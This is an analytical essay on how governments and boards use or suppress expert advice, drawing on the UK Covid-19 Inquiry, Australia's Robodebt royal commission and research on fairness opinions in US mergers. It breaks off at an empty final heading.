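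In a paper from the days before 16 March, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials asked ministers whether to tell households to stay at home immediately or wait one to three weeks. They asked ministers to agree to delay two other measures by one to three weeks, when the effect "would probably be better". Ministers were also to discuss closing schools and restricting mass gatherings, though SAGE had not yet advised either.

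*SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) show that on 13 March the scientists wanted household isolation, and social distancing for elderly and vulnerable people, to begin soon. They were still considering wider restrictions and planned to review them on 17 March. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the spread would risk overwhelming hospitals.

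On 16 March the government advised people to isolate, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. Two days later the Cabinet Office asked SAGE and the health department for evidence on tightening these measures, up to a "lockdown" (*SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020* (2020)). Johnson announced a compulsory national lockdown on 23 March.

Ministers used "following the science", or a variation of it, at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April. Scientific advisers stood beside them, and viewers could not check what SAGE had said.

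Hallett concluded that the lockdown was justified but a week late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling suggesting that a compulsory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Hallett gave this as 48% of first-wave deaths in her publication-day statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The number is uncertain because models of this kind usually assume that people change their behaviour only when a government intervenes. But the case for acting sooner does not depend on the exact number, since infections were growing exponentially.

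Scientists were responsible for part of the delay in locking down. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his subgroup had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because he was not sure they were politically acceptable. Some scientists were therefore guessing what ministers would accept while ministers waited for their advice. A December 2020 report by the Institute for Government put more of the responsibility on ministers. It found that they had used incomplete scientific advice to fill gaps in their own strategy, and that their insistence on following the science was a big factor in the delay (The Register's *'Following the science' rhetoric led to delay to UK COVID-19 lockdown* (2020)).

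Ministers do seem to have used SAGE's advice to make their decisions. The advice came first, and policy changed within days of the new estimates. There was little contrary advice, although this is partly because the minutes left out dissent. The scientists could have said no, but they could not see which options were open, and some ruled out options in advance, which weakens advice even if nobody applies pressure.

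### Eat Out to Help Out

England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July 2020, although advisers had warned that this was high-risk. The Treasury, under the chancellor Rishi Sunak, had designed Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that paid half the price of restaurant meals during August.

In an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), the Treasury said it drew up Eat Out to Help Out in May and June 2020 because it feared widespread unemployment if people did not start spending again. It stressed that restaurants had to follow "Covid-Secure" rules, which the government had designed with health and scientific experts. Diners claimed the discount on more than 160 million meals. The scheme cost about £849 million, against a Treasury forecast of £500 million, according to the Institute for Government's *The Treasury's attempt to repair Eat Out to Help Out's reputation*.

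Witnesses told the Inquiry that nobody asked Whitty, Vallance or SAGE about the scheme before its launch (openDemocracy). Vallance testified that the public message until then had been that mixing indoors with other households was high-risk, and that the government was now paying people to do it. If anyone had asked him, he would have warned that transmission would increase (openDemocracy).

Sunak told the Inquiry that he had not thought the scheme was a risk and that it was a sensible way to protect jobs as businesses reopened. Johnson said that nobody had presented it to him as a gamble, and that he would have been "perplexed" if it had got past the advisers (PoliticsHome). Sunak also denies that it caused the second wave, though some research suggests it helped spread the virus. The Treasury told journalists that new data showed no link, but the Institute for Government called the Treasury's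 analysis "pretty thin".

Judged by the four signs, scientific advice played no part in this decision. The scientists had no chance to say no, ministers had no formal objection to answer, and Vallance's warning became public only at the Inquiry. Nobody can know whether it would have changed Sunak's mind.

Johnson's answer suggests he assumed the scientists had checked the scheme. When a government constantly says it follows the science, its own prime minister may come to believe it, as well as the public. The "Covid-Secure" rules could encourage the same mistake, because they covered how to run a restaurant safely but not whether to pay people to eat there.

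Ministers may have avoided asking because they expected an unwelcome answer, which would be an example of the strategic ignorance that Boswell and Chabal describe. But the Treasury may equally have seen the scheme as economic policy and assumed that the decision to reopen had already settled the health question, and the evidence fits both explanations.

### The autumn delay

When infections rose again in September 2020, ministers sought more opinions. On 20 September Johnson met scientists who dissented from the prevailing advice, along with Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. A Treasury briefing that month advised Sunak to "push back strongly" against a proposed "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the spread. It called the economic effects "catastrophic" but did not analyse the economic damage if infections kept rising. In October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS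 economic analysis".

The government chose weaker restrictions, then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened or possibly prevented that lockdown.

Johnson's meeting with the dissenters counts in his favour, because a leader who wants only political cover has little reason to seek out disagreement. The Treasury's briefing is harder to defend, because a minister cannot judge whether a lockdown is too expensive without an estimate of the cost of not imposing one. In its analysis of the report, the Institute for Government describes the civil service's advice as narrow and at times incoherent.

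### What the phrase did to responsibility

Hallett objected that "following the science" implied that scientists all agreed and that science alone determined policy, when ministers were also weighing economic, social and political considerations. She concluded that ministers had obscured their own accountability by suggesting that scientists had dictated policy. Publishing SAGE's advice without the economic advice added to the impression that science was the only influence.

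The advisers largely agreed with her. Whitty called the idea potentially misleading. Vallance said ministers "wanted to sort of slightly hide behind this at times". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, thought ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" for unpalatable decisions.

Several politicians rejected the criticism. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists had offered advice, which politicians had considered before deciding. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen the limits of "following the science" after talking to Whitty on 28 February 2020, because only elected politicians could settle the moral dilemmas involved. Hallett pointed out that the government's messages did not reflect this.

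A witness statement released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), apparently from Matt Hancock, the health secretary, makes a stronger case for relying on the scientists. The government had planned for influenza but faced a coronavirus. For some time nobody knew whether people without symptoms could pass it on, so the advice had to change often. Ministers could not have worked out for themselves how a new virus spread, and overruling the experts on instinct in early March would have been hard to justify. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's first minister, called following the science a "comfort blanket" for society, a way to make sure ministers acted rationally.

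This justifies relying on scientists for facts and probabilities, but not leaving them to decide how much risk a country should accept, because no model can determine how many deaths would justify closing schools. A submission defending SAGE, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), also insists that the choice belongs to elected politicians. Experts can be wrong about the facts too. In *Scientific advice likely to face scrutiny*, the BBC's health correspondent, Triggle, reported that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. A minister who waits for experts to become certain while an epidemic is growing is also taking a risk.

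The Inquiry did not measure whether the phrase led the public to blame ministers less. If the phrase protected Johnson, it did not do so for long. In November 2025 bereaved families criticised his silence about mistakes in the pandemic, and Uddin reported in *Covid inquiry latest* that Johnson could face legal action.

### The cost to the advisers

Scientists who had agreed to give technical advice became public figures. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam said people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and police had asked the family to leave home for a few days. Photographers waited outside some scientists' houses. Devi Sridhar, a public health professor who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and did not know whether she would serve on an advisory group again.

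It is uncertain how far ministers' language caused the abuse. Hallett wrote in her report that the phrase "might have contributed" to it. In her statement on publication day she was firmer, attributing the abuse to the false impression that governments were acting solely on SAGE's advice. The report's wording is safer, since some people would probably have turned on the scientists who appeared on television however ministers had described their policy.

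The modellers also suffered from the way ministers used their work. In autumn 2020 they drafted worst-case scenarios, which estimate how bad things could realistically get if the government took no countermeasures. Ministers cited these scenarios in public to help justify the November lockdown. When the worst did not happen, newspapers and some politicians accused the modellers of making bad predictions, even though the lockdown was meant to prevent that outcome.

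### The recommendations and the government's response

Five of the report's 19 recommendations concern scientific advice. One would make Northern Ireland's chief medical officer independent of its health department. The others ask for:

- representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at SAGE from the start of an emergency;
- a register of willing experts, which the government would refresh through open calls;
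- routine publication of scientific, economic and social advice, and of advisory groups' minutes, unless there is a good reason such as national security or personal safety;
- standard terms for advisers, covering their responsibilities, payment for time away from their jobs, and help with wellbeing and security.

Hallett also suggested that ministers say "informed by the science" instead, though she admitted that even this leaves out the other factors they have to balance.

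In its response of 25 March 2026, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the recommendations. It had already changed its guidance so that the three devolved governments' chief scientific advisers can observe SAGE from the outset. It promised to refresh its register of experts and to revise how it selects them during 2026, but it committed only to "explore" open calls. It also promised to update advisers' terms by 2027 and to write guidance on when their employers might receive compensation. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), a page last updated on 27 November 2026, links to a progress dashboard.

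The government's response is weakest on publication, which would do most to stop ministers from using advice as cover. Guidance from 2024 provides for publishing SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", and the government undertook to do so as soon as practicable. It did not specifically promise to publish economic advice. It also reserved the right of a future government to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including "public opinion", a much broader exception than those in the recommendation. Ministers could use it to withhold advice when the public was most likely to object to their decision.

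## Unwelcome advice in Australia's Robodebt scheme

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials kept unwelcome advice from people who might have acted on it, whereas British ministers publicised the advice they received by saying that they were "following the science". Robodebt, an automated system for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019, although the government's own lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

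In August 2022 a new Labor government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, to find out how this had happened. The government took little risk, because its opponents had created the scheme. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "crude and cruel" in the overview of her findings, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

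### How averaging created false debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, and the Department of Social Services made welfare policy. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year.

The payments department had long compared these totals with what people had declared. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, asking employers for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, the department used a computer system to ask people to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual total, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their income.

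Suppose a shop worker earns $26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. From January to June she truthfully declares no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The computer divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to have been entitled to nothing, and the department demands 13 payments back, or $6,500. A 10% penalty brings this to $7,150, although she owes nothing. (The figures and the benefit rule are invented.)

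By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet proposal

The payments department came up with the idea in 2014 and told the policy department, which asked its own lawyers for advice. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), by the senior barrister assisting the Royal Commission, describes what followed. Simon Jordan wrote the advice and Anne Pulford approved it. They advised that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff gave the same warning. The lawyers' wording was cautious, but Cameron Brown, a former director in the policy department, called the advice "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to SBS.

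LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that Holmes found no evidence that the policy department sent this advice to the payments department at the time. This made little difference, because by mid-January 2015 Kathryn Campbell, the payments department's most senior official, and her deputy Malisa Golightly both knew that the policy department thought the law would have to change.

In February, officials prepared a brief for Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister. Crikey quotes Holmes's finding that Mark Withnell, a manager in the payments department, removed references to averaging and new legislation from the wording. The policy department also softened its objections under pressure from Golightly. The final brief still told Morrison that the scheme needed a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February and asked the departments to keep working on the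 idea, including the legal changes.

Six days later, the payments department had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was needed. The scheme still used averaging, but the drafters didn't mention it and claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. A committee of senior ministers approved the proposal on 25 March.

Holmes thought it was not credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. The proposal still provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had only fallen from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. According to The Law Association of New Zealand, Holmes found that Campbell had said nothing about the misleading omission because Campbell knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that it could not produce the savings without averaging. A change to the law would have had to alter people's past entitlements and pass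 a Senate the government did not control.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials in the policy department while they were preparing the proposal. Some of them may therefore have sincerely believed that the payments department had dealt with the legal problem.

Morrison says he relied on his departments' advice and that it was wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*. The proposal did tell ministers that no legislation was needed. But a few weeks earlier, Morrison had signed a brief stating that legislation was needed, so he had reason to ask what had changed.

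### A second opinion for the Ombudsman

In late 2016 the payments department began sending 20,000 notices a week, and newspapers ran many stories about people receiving false debts. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry.

The acting head of the payments department asked for legal advice, and staff approached the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service. Mark Gladman, a department lawyer, had already told a colleague that the argument for averaging was "weak" (InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023)). Later that month, a colleague advised the department's senior lawyer, Annette Musolino, in writing that the law did not allow averaging. Campbell returned from leave before the Solicitor had given an opinion, and Holmes concluded that Campbell told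 staff to stop the request.

The policy department asked Pulford for advice again. This time she wrote that officials could use averaged income "as a last resort" when someone had failed to provide information. She cited no law or court decision in support. Holmes concluded that a more senior official had pressured Pulford, and that the department had obtained the advice as "cover".

The policy department at first gave the Ombudsman the 2017 advice but not the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said that the payments department had since changed the scheme to let people correct their income. Holmes found that this was untrue and that people had always been able to do so. She added that the explanation made no sense, because when a person does not reply, an annual total still does not show what they earned in a particular fortnight.

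In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Staff from the payments department had contributed a good deal to the report, but ministers and officials cited it for years as independent proof that Robodebt was legal. The departments had turned advice they had obtained to protect themselves into an outside endorsement, which was much more useful to them.

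### The consultants' unfinished report

Campbell also hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017 to review the scheme. Crikey (2023) reports that the firm received $853,859 and never delivered its report. PwC had nearly finished a critical draft when officials said that a visual presentation would be enough. It gave a presentation for Alan Tudge, the human services minister, according to AAP's *PwC's $1m review failed to question robodebt legality*. The department later said it could find no evidence that its staff had received the draft.

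In the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a minister told Parliament that Holmes had described the draft as neutral in tone but damning in substance. The draft included a warning that the department had overstated the expected savings.

PwC partner Shane West told the Royal Commission that the presentation had satisfied the client. Holmes said his claim "challenges credulity" and suggested that the department had given PwC a "nod and a wink" to bury the report (InDaily's *Nod and a wink to bury negative robodebt report* (2023)). She found that Campbell had made sure the report did not come out, according to the Northern Daily Leader.

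The department was paying for the report anyway, so refusing it saved no money. In a presentation, consultants can tell senior people what they have found without leaving them a full report that Parliament or a journalist might ask to see. However, clients sometimes accept slides instead of a report, and nobody produced a written instruction to stop work.

### The Clayton Utz draft

A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled that averaging was unlawful, drawing on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. In 2018 the payments department referred the ruling to the policy department, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether it was right. In August the firm sent a draft advising that officials could not use averaging to determine someone's entitlement.

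The department paid for the draft legal advice but never asked for a final version or took any further action. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022) describes evidence that the draft was potentially "catastrophic" and that the law firm had offered to rework it "subtly". The department's secretary said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019 (Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*).

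Some officials may have dismissed such advice because they were certain the scheme was legal. Allyson Essex, who had worked on payment integrity, testified that she told Nathan Williamson, a deputy secretary, about advice that the scheme was not legal. She recalled him replying that it was "really clear that it's legal", though he was willing to consider robust advice (The New Daily's *Key robodebt defender set to face royal commission* (2023)). Holmes thought the draft should at least have led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal advice.

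### Ways of neutralising advice

Officials in the two departments used several methods to keep contrary advice from affecting the scheme, most of which did not require them to disagree openly with the adviser.

According to Greggery, the Royal Commission uncovered a practice of leaving legal advice unfinished when it was unhelpful to a department. A department can treat draft advice as provisional for as long as it likes. Senior officials may never see the draft, and anyone who does can say that the lawyers had not finished.

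Narrowing the question can produce an accurate answer that avoids the main problem. PwC's job was to help fix the scheme's operational faults, so even a published report might not have revealed that the scheme was illegal. Pulford's second opinion dealt with people who had not supplied information and did not address whether averaging could prove a debt at all. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again, but the payments department persuaded the office to leave the issue out of its 2019 report.

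Withholding unwelcome advice works well when decision makers rely on a summary. The ministers who approved the scheme saw a proposal that left out the lawyers' objections, and the Ombudsman at first received only the favourable opinion.

Officials also avoided unwelcome advice by not asking for more. In mid-2017 Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, argued at a conference that Robodebt was unlawful. Lawyers from both departments were in the audience. Musolino dismissed his points in a summary for Campbell, who noted it and requested no further advice. Christian Porter, Morrison's successor as social services minister, defended the scheme publicly. Holmes also criticised him, writing that he should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held, the Goulburn Post reports.

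The payments department also avoided rulings that would have settled the question. When tribunal members overturned averaged debts, the department corrected the individual cases but did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of Madeleine Masterton, a student who had gone to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt and then cancelled the remaining $700 or so, hoping to end the case. Cancelling it cost little compared with the more than $1 billion the government had expected from the scheme.

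All of these methods can have innocent explanations. Lawyers leave drafts unfinished when a question stops mattering, and agencies often settle small cases to save money. In Robodebt, officials finished and used the favourable 2017 advice within weeks but left the unfavourable 2018 draft untouched for more than a year. This difference in treatment is better evidence of motive than either event alone. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had compared how the departments handled legal drafts on uncontroversial subjects.

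The officials' best defence was that averaging was not entirely new. Staff had used it before in limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement, and it was arguably the best available evidence about people who did not respond. This may explain why some officials believed the scheme was lawful, but not why they left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. If they had considered it ordinary and legal, they could easily have described it.

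### Consequences up to 2026

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period. The government conceded a second Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato, and in November it stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. The government had promised that the whole package of measures that included Robodebt would save $1.7 billion. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving Robodebt demands.

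The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

The consequences for individuals were lighter. PwC promised to repay its fee and parted with a partner who had testified. The public service set up a taskforce, with independent reviewers, to decide whether officials had broken its code of conduct (Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*). The taskforce could recommend sanctions only for people still in the public service.

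Holmes had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of them, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a deputy secretary in the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, partly by leaving out the 2014 advice. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have heard key admissions they had made to it. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. It was not reviewing the whole scheme, so its findings do not overturn Holmes's other criticisms of the four.

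Several of Holmes's recommendations would make the officials' methods harder to use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments sending proposals to Cabinet ministers attach any legal advice on whether legislation is needed. The two welfare agencies would have to get a final version of any draft legal advice within three months of receiving it, or record why they did not need one. Department heads would have a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

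The government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and the anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out those on budget proposals and dealing with the Ombudsman. The government rejected a closing recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Greggery considers this a significant omission because the two departments had wrongly labelled papers "Cabinet in Confidence" and then refused to release them.

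## Fairness opinions in mergers

Company directors who agree to a merger usually pay an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter on whether the price is fair, and show it to shareholders before the vote. The letter nearly always supports the directors. Defenders of the practice think it helps directors judge an offer, while critics think directors buy the letter as protection against lawsuits. Researchers can test these claims better than most claims about advice, because listed companies publish the letters and investors' reactions can be measured through share prices.

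### What the letter says

The bank writes a letter to the board of a company that is buying another company or being sold. It lists the documents it studied and the assumptions it made, and concludes that the price is "fair, from a financial point of view" to the company or its shareholders. Banks normally add that they relied on the company's forecasts without checking them.

Bowers and Latham (2004), in *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003*, point out that a bank can call an offer fair without believing it is the best the company could expect. A fairness opinion also leaves open whether the merger makes business sense and how shareholders should vote.

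According to the Journal of Accountancy, American law seldom requires a fairness opinion and sets no qualifications for writing one. Investment banks write most of them, though accounting firms, appraisers and consultants sometimes do. Courts have said that the writer should be "qualified and independent", but it is usually the bank that arranged the merger.

### How the bank earns its fee

In 2024 the private equity firm Bain Capital bought the financial software company Envestnet for about $4.5 billion, and some shareholders sued. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Berger v. Fox* (2026), Envestnet had agreed to pay its adviser, Morgan Stanley, $3 million for its fairness opinion and about $50 million in total if the sale went through. About $47 million of the bank's fee therefore depended on the sale when it told the board whether the price was fair.

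The total fee was 1.1% of the sale price, which gave the bank a reason to seek a higher price, as the court noted. But the bank stood to gain far more from completing the sale than from raising the price. Suppose Morgan Stanley could have demanded 5% more from Bain, at some risk that Bain would walk away. If Bain had agreed, the fee would have risen by about $2.5 million. If Bain had walked away, the bank would have lost about $47 million, so the demand would have paid off for the bank only if the risk was below about 5%.

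Bain offered $63.15 a share, and the shares had stood at $56.54 before news of a possible sale affected them. If they would have returned to that price after a failed sale, the same demand would have been worth a much bigger risk of losing the sale, up to about 32%.

Several studies have nevertheless failed to find the harm one would expect from such fees:

- Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that investors were no more suspicious of an opinion when the bank's fee depended on completing the deal.
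- Cain, in *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, found that banks advising buyers were too optimistic about what the other company was worth, but no more so when their fees were contingent.
- Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005) found that sellers who paid their banks a more fixed fee did not get higher prices. Contingent fees also tended to be larger, which makes sense if they compensate the bank for the risk of earning nothing.

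These results weaken the argument that the fee itself distorts the opinion. They give less support to the claim that the banks are independent, because a bank on a fixed fee still wants the same executives to hire it for their next merger. Banks also have a reputation to protect, and supporters of fairness opinions argue that this discourages them from approving whatever price a client suggests.

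### How a bank builds a valuation range

Banks usually rely on a discounted cash flow analysis. It adds up the cash they expect a company to generate, but counts later amounts for less, because investors could earn a return on money they had now. If they could earn 10% elsewhere, $100 due in a year is worth $100 ÷ 1.10, or about $91, today. Banks normally calculate this rate, called the discount rate, as a weighted average of the returns that the company's lenders and shareholders demand.

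A bank forecasts each year's cash for several years and then assumes steady growth. If the cash grows at a constant rate from the start, the whole sum reduces to a short formula:

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares and no debt. It will generate $100 million next year, and that amount will grow by 3% a year.

| Discount rate | Value of the company | Value per share |
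|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1,667 million | $16.67 |
| 9.5% | $1,538 million | $15.38 |
| 10% | $1,429 million | $14.29 |
| 10.5% | $1,333 million | $13.33 |

A buyer offers $13.50 a share. If the bank uses discount rates from 9% to 10%, its range is $14.29 to $16.67 and the offer is too low. If it uses 9.5% to 10.5%, the range becomes $13.33 to $15.38 and the bank can call the same offer fair. Honest analysts can easily disagree by half a percentage point. Cutting the growth rate from 3% to 2.5% would move the range by the same amount, since only the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate matters.

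The growth assumption made a similar difference at Envestnet. In April 2024 Morgan Stanley's preliminary analysis valued the company at $60.75 to $77.00 a share assuming 3% growth, $63.50 to $80.50 assuming 4%, and $66.50 to $84.00 assuming 5%. Only the lowest range includes the $63.15 that Bain eventually paid. Even with growth fixed at 3%, the top of the range is 27% above the bottom, and the bank could have called any price in between fair, which gives a board a lot of freedom.

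### Smith v. Van Gorkom

Fairness opinions became routine because of a lawsuit over the sale of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, arranged to sell it to the Pritzker family for $55 a share, nearly 50% above the market price. He described the sale to his board in 20 minutes. The directors approved it after about two hours, without a valuation study or a chance to read the merger agreement beforehand.

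In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had breached their duty to make an informed decision. Many large American companies register in Delaware, so its courts largely set the standard for directors' conduct. They normally apply the business judgment rule, which protects directors from liability for a bad outcome if they decided rationally, in good faith and on an informed basis. Trans Union's directors did not meet the last condition because they had relied on what Van Gorkom, the chief executive, told them. The court said the law did not require a fairness opinion, but it noted that nobody had consulted an outside expert. The directors were personally liable, and the case later settled for $23.5 million.

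The ruling gave other boards a reason to get fairness opinions. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, half-jokingly told the Journal of Accountancy that it was "a full employment act for investment bankers". Bowers and Latham found strong evidence that buyers changed their use of fairness opinions after 1985, whether or not they were Delaware companies, and weaker evidence for the companies being bought. They tried to allow for trends over time, but a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the ruling from other changes in the takeover market.

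The legal scholar Daniel Fischel criticised the Trans Union ruling in the year it appeared. *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions* (Liu, 2015) summarises his argument that a company will always find an expert willing to call a price well above the market price "fair". Trans Union's directors could have bought such an opinion on the $55 offer and sold at the same price. Fischel therefore regarded the cost of fairness opinions as a court-imposed tax that would make mergers rarer and less profitable for investors.

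In 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies adopt a charter clause that protects directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on advisers they selected with reasonable care. The charter clause removed much of the danger that *Van Gorkom* had created, yet boards kept buying fairness opinions, so fear of personal liability can't fully explain the practice. An opinion may still help a board defend a sale in court before it closes or persuade shareholders to vote for it. It may also have become something a proper board is expected to have, like the formal structures that Meyer and Rowan described.

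### Opinions bought by acquirers

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied mergers between 1994 and 2003, in which 80% of target companies and 37% of acquirers obtained fairness opinions. Targets' opinions did not affect deal outcomes. Acquirers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and a lower one still if several advisers gave opinions. But their share-price return around the announcement was 2.3% lower than for acquirers without an opinion. The gap was widest when the premium was high, and they concluded that investors were sceptical of these deals.

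These results are hard to reconcile if the opinion caused both of them, because shareholders should welcome a lower price. A more likely explanation is that boards buy opinions for deals they already doubt, and investors share those doubts. Comparing deals with and without opinions cannot separate the effect of the opinion from the reason for buying it. Liu cites two similar studies that found larger gaps, of 3.9% and 4.19%, but they are open to the same objection.

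Makhija and Narayanan found that investors on both sides marked down deals with fairness opinions, though less if the bank had a good reputation. They also found evidence suggesting that boards wanted the opinions as legal cover against unhappy shareholders. Their data came from a commercial database that Kisgen and colleagues consider incomplete, especially for targets. Some deals in the "no opinion" group may therefore have had one, which makes the comparison less reliable. The reputation result is some evidence that the opinions are not only for show, because if they were, investors would have no reason to care who signed them. However, the best-known banks may also attract better deals, which could explain the result.

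Liu used a stock exchange rule to separate the effect of an opinion from the reasons boards buy one. The main American exchanges require the acquirer's shareholders to vote if it pays for a merger by issuing new shares worth more than 20% of its existing ones. In 2,768 deals from 1996 to 2011, Liu found that acquirers were much more likely to buy an opinion above this threshold. A company that issues 21% probably differs little from one that issues 19%, so any jump in returns at the threshold should come from something that changes there. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design.

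The estimated effect is the jump in returns at the line divided by the jump in the share of acquirers that buy an opinion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of acquirers just below the line buy an opinion, 80% just above it do, and returns are one percentage point higher above the line. Each extra opinion would then raise returns by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 percentage points. Liu's actual estimates were positive, both for the acquirer's own shares and for the two companies together, and held up when she measured returns in different ways.

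This is better evidence than the simple comparisons, but the shareholder vote begins at the same line as the jump in opinions. If managers choose better deals when shareholders can reject them, Liu's method would attribute an effect of the vote to the letter. Managers who expect to lose a vote can also keep the new shares just below 20%, which would leave more bad deals on that side. Liu found that companies near the line had similar characteristics, but she could not observe how worried their managers were about losing a vote. The method also reveals little about deals far from the line, including all-cash deals. The study gives good reason to doubt that the letters harm acquirers, but it is less certain that they help.

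### Opinions bought by targets

Nearly every large target company now gets a fairness opinion, so researchers cannot easily compare targets with and without one. They have instead examined the valuations behind the opinions.

Cain collected valuations from mergers between 1998 and 2005. On average, acquirers' banks valued the target well above the price their clients were paying, which made the purchase look like a bargain. Targets' banks were accurate on average. Cain and David Denis later published a study of more than 500 valuations from fairness opinions, which Cain's university announced in *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012).

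Cain's research examined how share prices reacted when shareholders first saw the valuation. If the target's own bank had valued it above the offer price, the acquirer's shares tended to rise, apparently because investors had not known that the acquirer was getting more than it was paying for. This is good evidence that the valuations contained new information, which the target's board might have used to demand a higher price.

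Shaffer, in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, tested whether the valuations were right, which is difficult because a company stops trading after it is bought. He studied a small group of mergers that collapsed unexpectedly after the valuations came out, usually because of regulators. Over the following months and years, targets with higher valuations had better returns than those with lower ones, even after he adjusted for the lost merger premium. For completed mergers, he estimated the target's value from the acquirer's later performance, and the valuation again helped to predict it. The banks may have seen confidential information or noticed when the market was wrong.

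Shaffer also looked for signs that banks adjusted their valuations to suit the price. He estimated the discount rate each bank should have used, given financial theory and normal practice, and compared it with the one it chose. When the premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks used a discount rate about 0.1 points higher on average, which reduces a typical valuation by the equivalent of about 1.5 points of premium. If the board of a company with a $100 share price accepted $135 instead of $140, the bank's valuation would fall by about $1.50, covering up roughly 30% of the $5 difference.

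This bias shrank in later years, especially among investment banks. Shaffer thinks the likely cause was the Delaware court's criticism of Goldman Sachs's valuations in a case about the mining company Southern Peru. The published version of his research, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?*, distinguishes this catering to management from legitimate disagreements about value. He warns that a valuation can be informative on average but unreliable in a particular deal.

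Liu found that the share of targets with more than one fairness opinion rose from 7% to 25% during her sample period. Multiple opinions were more common in large or hostile deals, and in buyouts by the target's own managers, who benefit from a low price even though they work for the selling shareholders. Boards in these cases might want better information, or they might want legal protection because they face a greater risk of being sued.

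Liu estimated that multiple fairness opinions raised the target's return by 31% over about two months around the announcement. She used a two-stage method to try to isolate the part of the decision to get multiple opinions that is unrelated to the deal's quality. The estimate is hard to believe because it is about as large as many takeover premiums, and it probably reflects other differences between the deals.

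### Ritual or information

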